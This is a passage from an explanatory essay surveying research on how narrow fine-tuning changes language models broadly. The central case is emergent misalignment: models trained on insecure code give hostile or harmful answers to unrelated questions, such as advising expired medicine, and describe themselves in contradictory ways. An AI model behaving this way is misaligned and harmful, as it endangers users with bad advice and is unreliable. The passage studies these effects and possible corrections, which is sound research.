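Even without special training, a model's behavior at small stakes is an unreliable guide to its behavior at large ones. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk, but about 15% when the gamble was worth $10 million. A test with $10 gambles would not have predicted this increase. The increase is not inconsistent in itself, since one set of values can make someone more cautious with larger sums.

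### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on many unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as advising a bored user to take expired medicine. The original GPT-4o never did so. For the more recent GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

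The apparent purpose of the answers seems to matter more than their content. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching, training on the same code did not lead to broadly harmful answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a character-like pattern of activity that exists in the model before the narrow training. Suppressing this pattern during training reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the narrow training produced them.

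The effects of narrow training don't always spread like this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would work in the model they followed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad.

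This evidence makes a broad correction more plausible, because it shows that training on a small set of examples can change a model's behavior far beyond those examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* attributes this to general harmfulness being a more stable and efficient solution for the model than harmfulness only in the narrow task. If consistent preferences were likewise easier to learn than a list of exceptions, exploitation might teach them. But Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs suggest that answering "50%" to everything can be even easier to learn than consistent preferences.

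What spread in these experiments was also a trait, and the models that acquired it became less consistent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models each of 175 clear questions 20 times. They chose questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that a contradiction would be hard to excuse as indifference. Another model sorted the 20 answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into position k, the measure of contradiction is

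H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero when all 20 answers agree. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. Asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities.

The two models that contradicted themselves most had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage. But other models lost nothing on that test and still contradicted themselves more than the original model did. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which some models behave harmfully but don't identify themselves as misaligned.

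If a developer retrains a model on a narrow set of recorded exploits, the model may become less consistent elsewhere. Mixing in ordinary data might prevent this. When Graham and colleagues did so while training two models with a political slant, contradictions returned to the level of the original model. However, they ran only a few such trials, and the slanted models had already been less contradictory than the one trained on insecure code.

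### Designed penalties and scattered losses

Most of the successful corrections used training data that a researcher had designed to expose contradictions, so a model that gave inconsistent answers could hardly avoid a penalty. Dragonevskiy's trader always had both prices it needed, because the program queried the model about a claim and its denial, or about the same claim in two formats. Yamin and colleagues turned each of 200 cases into 40 decisions by varying the costs and the framing.

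Deployment provides nothing like this. One customer may ask about a claim, and another may ask about its denial months later or not at all. A single price shows no contradiction, so there is nothing to penalize. When a trader does exploit a model, the loss shows an inconsistency in one set of preferences. It doesn't show how the model would answer related questions, which is needed to distinguish a fix for that one case from a general correction.

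A developer can close much of this gap by generating thousands of variants of a recorded loss and using Andrews's measures to penalize contradictions among the answers. The resulting correction might well generalize, but this method would work equally well if an employee had thought of the printer loop before release.

None of these studies tested the fifth premise directly. That would require training a model only on a few scattered losses from real use, with no generated variants, and then testing it on every rung of the ladder.
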